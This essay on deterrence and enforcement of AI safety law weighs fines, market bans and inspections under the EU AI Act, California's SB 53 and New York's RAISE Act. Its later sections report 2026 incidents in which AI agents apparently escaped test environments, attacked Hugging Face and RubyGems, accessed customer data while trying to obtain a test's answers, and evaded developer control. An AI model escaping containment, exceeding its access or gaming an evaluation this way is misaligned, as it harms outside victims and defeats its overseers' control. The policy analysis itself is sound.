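By Becker's formula, a breach is profitable if the gain exceeds the chance of punishment times the penalty. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would gain €300 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing a model early. The EU caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €600 million, so the breach is profitable unless the chance of punishment is at least 50%. A gain of that size is plausible, because such a company takes in about €385 million a week.

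That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission set the fine at €120 million, a fifth of the cap, the breach would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

The power to take a model off the market could cost far more than the fine. Suppose the EU provides a quarter of the company's revenue, all of it from the offending model. A three-month ban would cost €1.25 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine. (The loss of profit would be smaller, since some costs would fall too.)

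The table shows how likely punishment must be before a breach worth 300 million, in euros or dollars, stops paying.

| Penalty for a single violation | Maximum cost | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | €600 million | 50% |
| EU fine and three-month market ban | €1.85 billion | 16% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | none: the breach always pays |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | none: the breach always pays |

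Even if punishment were certain, California would need to prove 300 separate violations to cancel the gain, and New York would need to prove 101. A 50% chance of one $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $500,000. Unless prosecutors can use other statutes, the state laws must therefore work mainly through the disclosures they require and the embarrassment of losing in court.

### What deters companies

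Criminologists know less about deterring companies than about deterring burglars, but they have some experiments. The broadest summary is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration. They found little evidence that new laws or punishments reduce corporate offending on their own. Offending fell most consistently where agencies combined tools such as inspections, penalties and advice. Many of the underlying studies had weak designs.

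Workplace safety provides the best evidence on inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency chose at random to inspect with similar workplaces that it could have chosen but didn't. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

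These inspectors could also impose fines, and the fines seem to matter. A 2016 review of safety enforcement by Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. However, workplaces that receive a penalty usually had more room to improve.

The most striking result on general deterrence comes from publicity about workplace safety fines, and research on scientific misconduct has nothing comparable. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about companies whose fines exceeded a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared the areas around workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson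 estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect.

Letting companies pay their own inspectors is a known weak point. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their emissions. Under the 2026 White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

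All of this evidence comes from settings where inspectors know what to look for. A missing guardrail is easy to recognise, but officials and scientists have not yet agreed on what counts as adequate containment of an AI agent. Inspections of AI companies will probably deter less until regulators learn which questions expose a weak system.

### A company compared with a scientist

Differences between AI companies and scientists change how well a threat of punishment should work.

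| Feature | How a company differs from a scientist | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | A regulator has a few dozen developers to watch, not hundreds of thousands of researchers | Easier |
| Size of the gain | A week's head start can be worth hundreds of millions | Harder |
| Evidence | Strangers can examine a published figure, but only the company holds the logs of an internal test | Harder |
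| Self-reporting | The law obliges companies to report serious incidents | Easier, if silence costs more than reporting |
| Whistleblowers | More insiders see the evidence, and many could easily find other work | Easier |
| Who pays | A funding ban falls on the fabricator, a fine on the shareholders | Harder |

The small number of companies may matter most, because it could make frequent inspections feasible. No science funder could visit 350,000 researchers twice a year, but the AI Office might be able to examine every major developer's test environment that often. If each examination had an independent 30% chance of finding a breach that lasted all year, the yearly chance of detection would be 51%, enough to deter the €300 million breach at the maximum fine.

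The AI Office would need enough staff to enforce the rules. Bertuzzi describes its resources as limited and notes that it competes with private companies for AI specialists. The Commission plans to rely partly on a scientific panel and outside safety firms. The Commission must also consider the Trump administration, which has attacked the EU's digital rules when they affect American companies. If this makes officials hesitate to fine an American developer, the chance of punishment falls even if inspections are good.

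A whistleblower at an AI company in California has better legal protection than a doctoral student who reports a supervisor usually has. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

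Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger rather than a breach must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger stems from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Few engineers who see a test go wrong could judge whether the risk is that large. It is simpler to report that the company broke its own published framework, so a detailed framework protects whistleblowers better than a vague one.

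Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, and an employee whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

Fines also fall mainly on shareholders rather than on the executives responsible. An executive who owns 0.1% of the company would bear €600,000 of a €600 million fine, and a bonus for meeting a release date might easily exceed that. Shareholders can dismiss the executive, but only afterwards, and only if they blame the breach rather than the regulator. One remedy is to sue the executive as well. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public, including children, names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

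### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

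California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. That is very fast by the standards of research misconduct. The Fernandez case at Rice took almost 17 years from complaint to debarment.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case is not built around SB 53, the state's new AI law, and that law's definitions suggest why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage to Hugging Face was surely far below the $1 billion threshold. A further category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but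 only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue for years over whether this incident met those conditions.

SB 53 may still apply to the case indirectly. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies are part of its published framework, breaking them also violates SB 53, and violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

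The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counts every misled user and finds 100,000 of them, the total is $500 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders changing how it works (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Those orders could restrain the company more than any fine under SB 53.

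OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Google have each disclosed that a model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. If rivals believe that only the most conspicuous offender gets sued, the case will deter them less, though it may still frighten them, as the press releases did in Johnson's study.

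OpenAI announced tighter isolation and more monitoring in its 26 August report, before Bonta announced the investigation in September. The lawsuit therefore can't have caused those changes, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble by then.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European case has moved more slowly and raises a harder legal question. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission had sent a first round of requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

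Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports on a Bloomberg story. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has also asked whether the attacks hit any EU-based organisation.

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before release, and both incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a test that reaches the real world only because an agent escapes fits that exception awkwardly.

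The Commission argues that the duty to assess a model's systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, the offence is the poor risk assessment that preceded the escape, and the research setting does not excuse it. This makes more practical sense, because the exemption would otherwise cover the stage at which developers run their least restricted models. But the exemption's wording is a real obstacle to that argument, and a court could side with the companies.

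If it does, the chance of an EU fine for this conduct is zero, so the expected fine is also zero despite the €600 million cap in the worked example. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from it, but the maximum penalty is too small to matter.

In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires. The reporting duty already applied, but the power to fine did not take effect for another three months. One missed report proves little, but the record of unenforced codes in science would lead us to expect it.

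Counts of disclosed incidents will be a poor measure of whether these cases deter anyone, for the same reason that retraction counts are. The AI Office would get a better measure by trying to break out of each developer's test environment on random dates, using the same methods each time, and tracking how often it succeeds.

### Objections to heavy enforcement

Critics of strict rules worry most about concealment. A company that expects a fine for every escaped agent has reason to stop looking for escapes, keep fewer logs and send its safety staff's reports through lawyers. Regulators would then know less than they do now, when developers publish detailed accounts of their own failures.

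Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company €30 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, and that an unreported incident has a 10% chance of becoming public, in which case the company loses the same €30 million and is also fined for not reporting. Staying silent is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds €270 million. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover that much, but California can demand only $1 million for a missed report.

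Regulators can also make reporting cheaper. If lenient treatment cut the cost of a reported incident to €10 million, a fine for silence of just over €70 million would be enough. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days to a system that NASA runs. Readers seem similarly lenient towards scientists who report their own errors.

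Confidentiality should also make reporting less damaging to companies. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous totals. But the press-release study suggests that the deterrent effect on other companies comes from publicity. Regulators can encourage reporting and still deter other companies by keeping prompt reports confidential and publishing the names of companies that hid an incident.

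The 2026 cases support both sides of this argument. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The official inquiry evidently brought out information that voluntary disclosure hadn't. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. A company facing penalties may well reveal more than it would have volunteered and still resist requests for information.

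Enforcement can also fail when a company doesn't know about an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. A penalty for silence would not have produced an earlier report, although a penalty for poor monitoring might have. Outside victims have no reason to protect the developer, and a rule letting them report directly to the regulator is easy to add. SB 53 already requires California to accept incident reports from members of the public.

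The remaining objection is that AI rules go out of date within months. The threshold of 10^26 operations may soon cover models far behind the frontier, or miss dangerous ones trained with fewer operations. From 2027 a California agency must review the definitions every year, but it can only make recommendations, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts. New York's office can adopt new requirements itself, which is faster. Europe's code of practice can also change without a new law.

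Penalties can also become outdated. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer facing a market ban can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would rather see regulators specify safeguards, possibly including a block on internet access until the company solves its safety problems. Such an order applies to the test environment, which a company is likely to keep using after it replaces the model.
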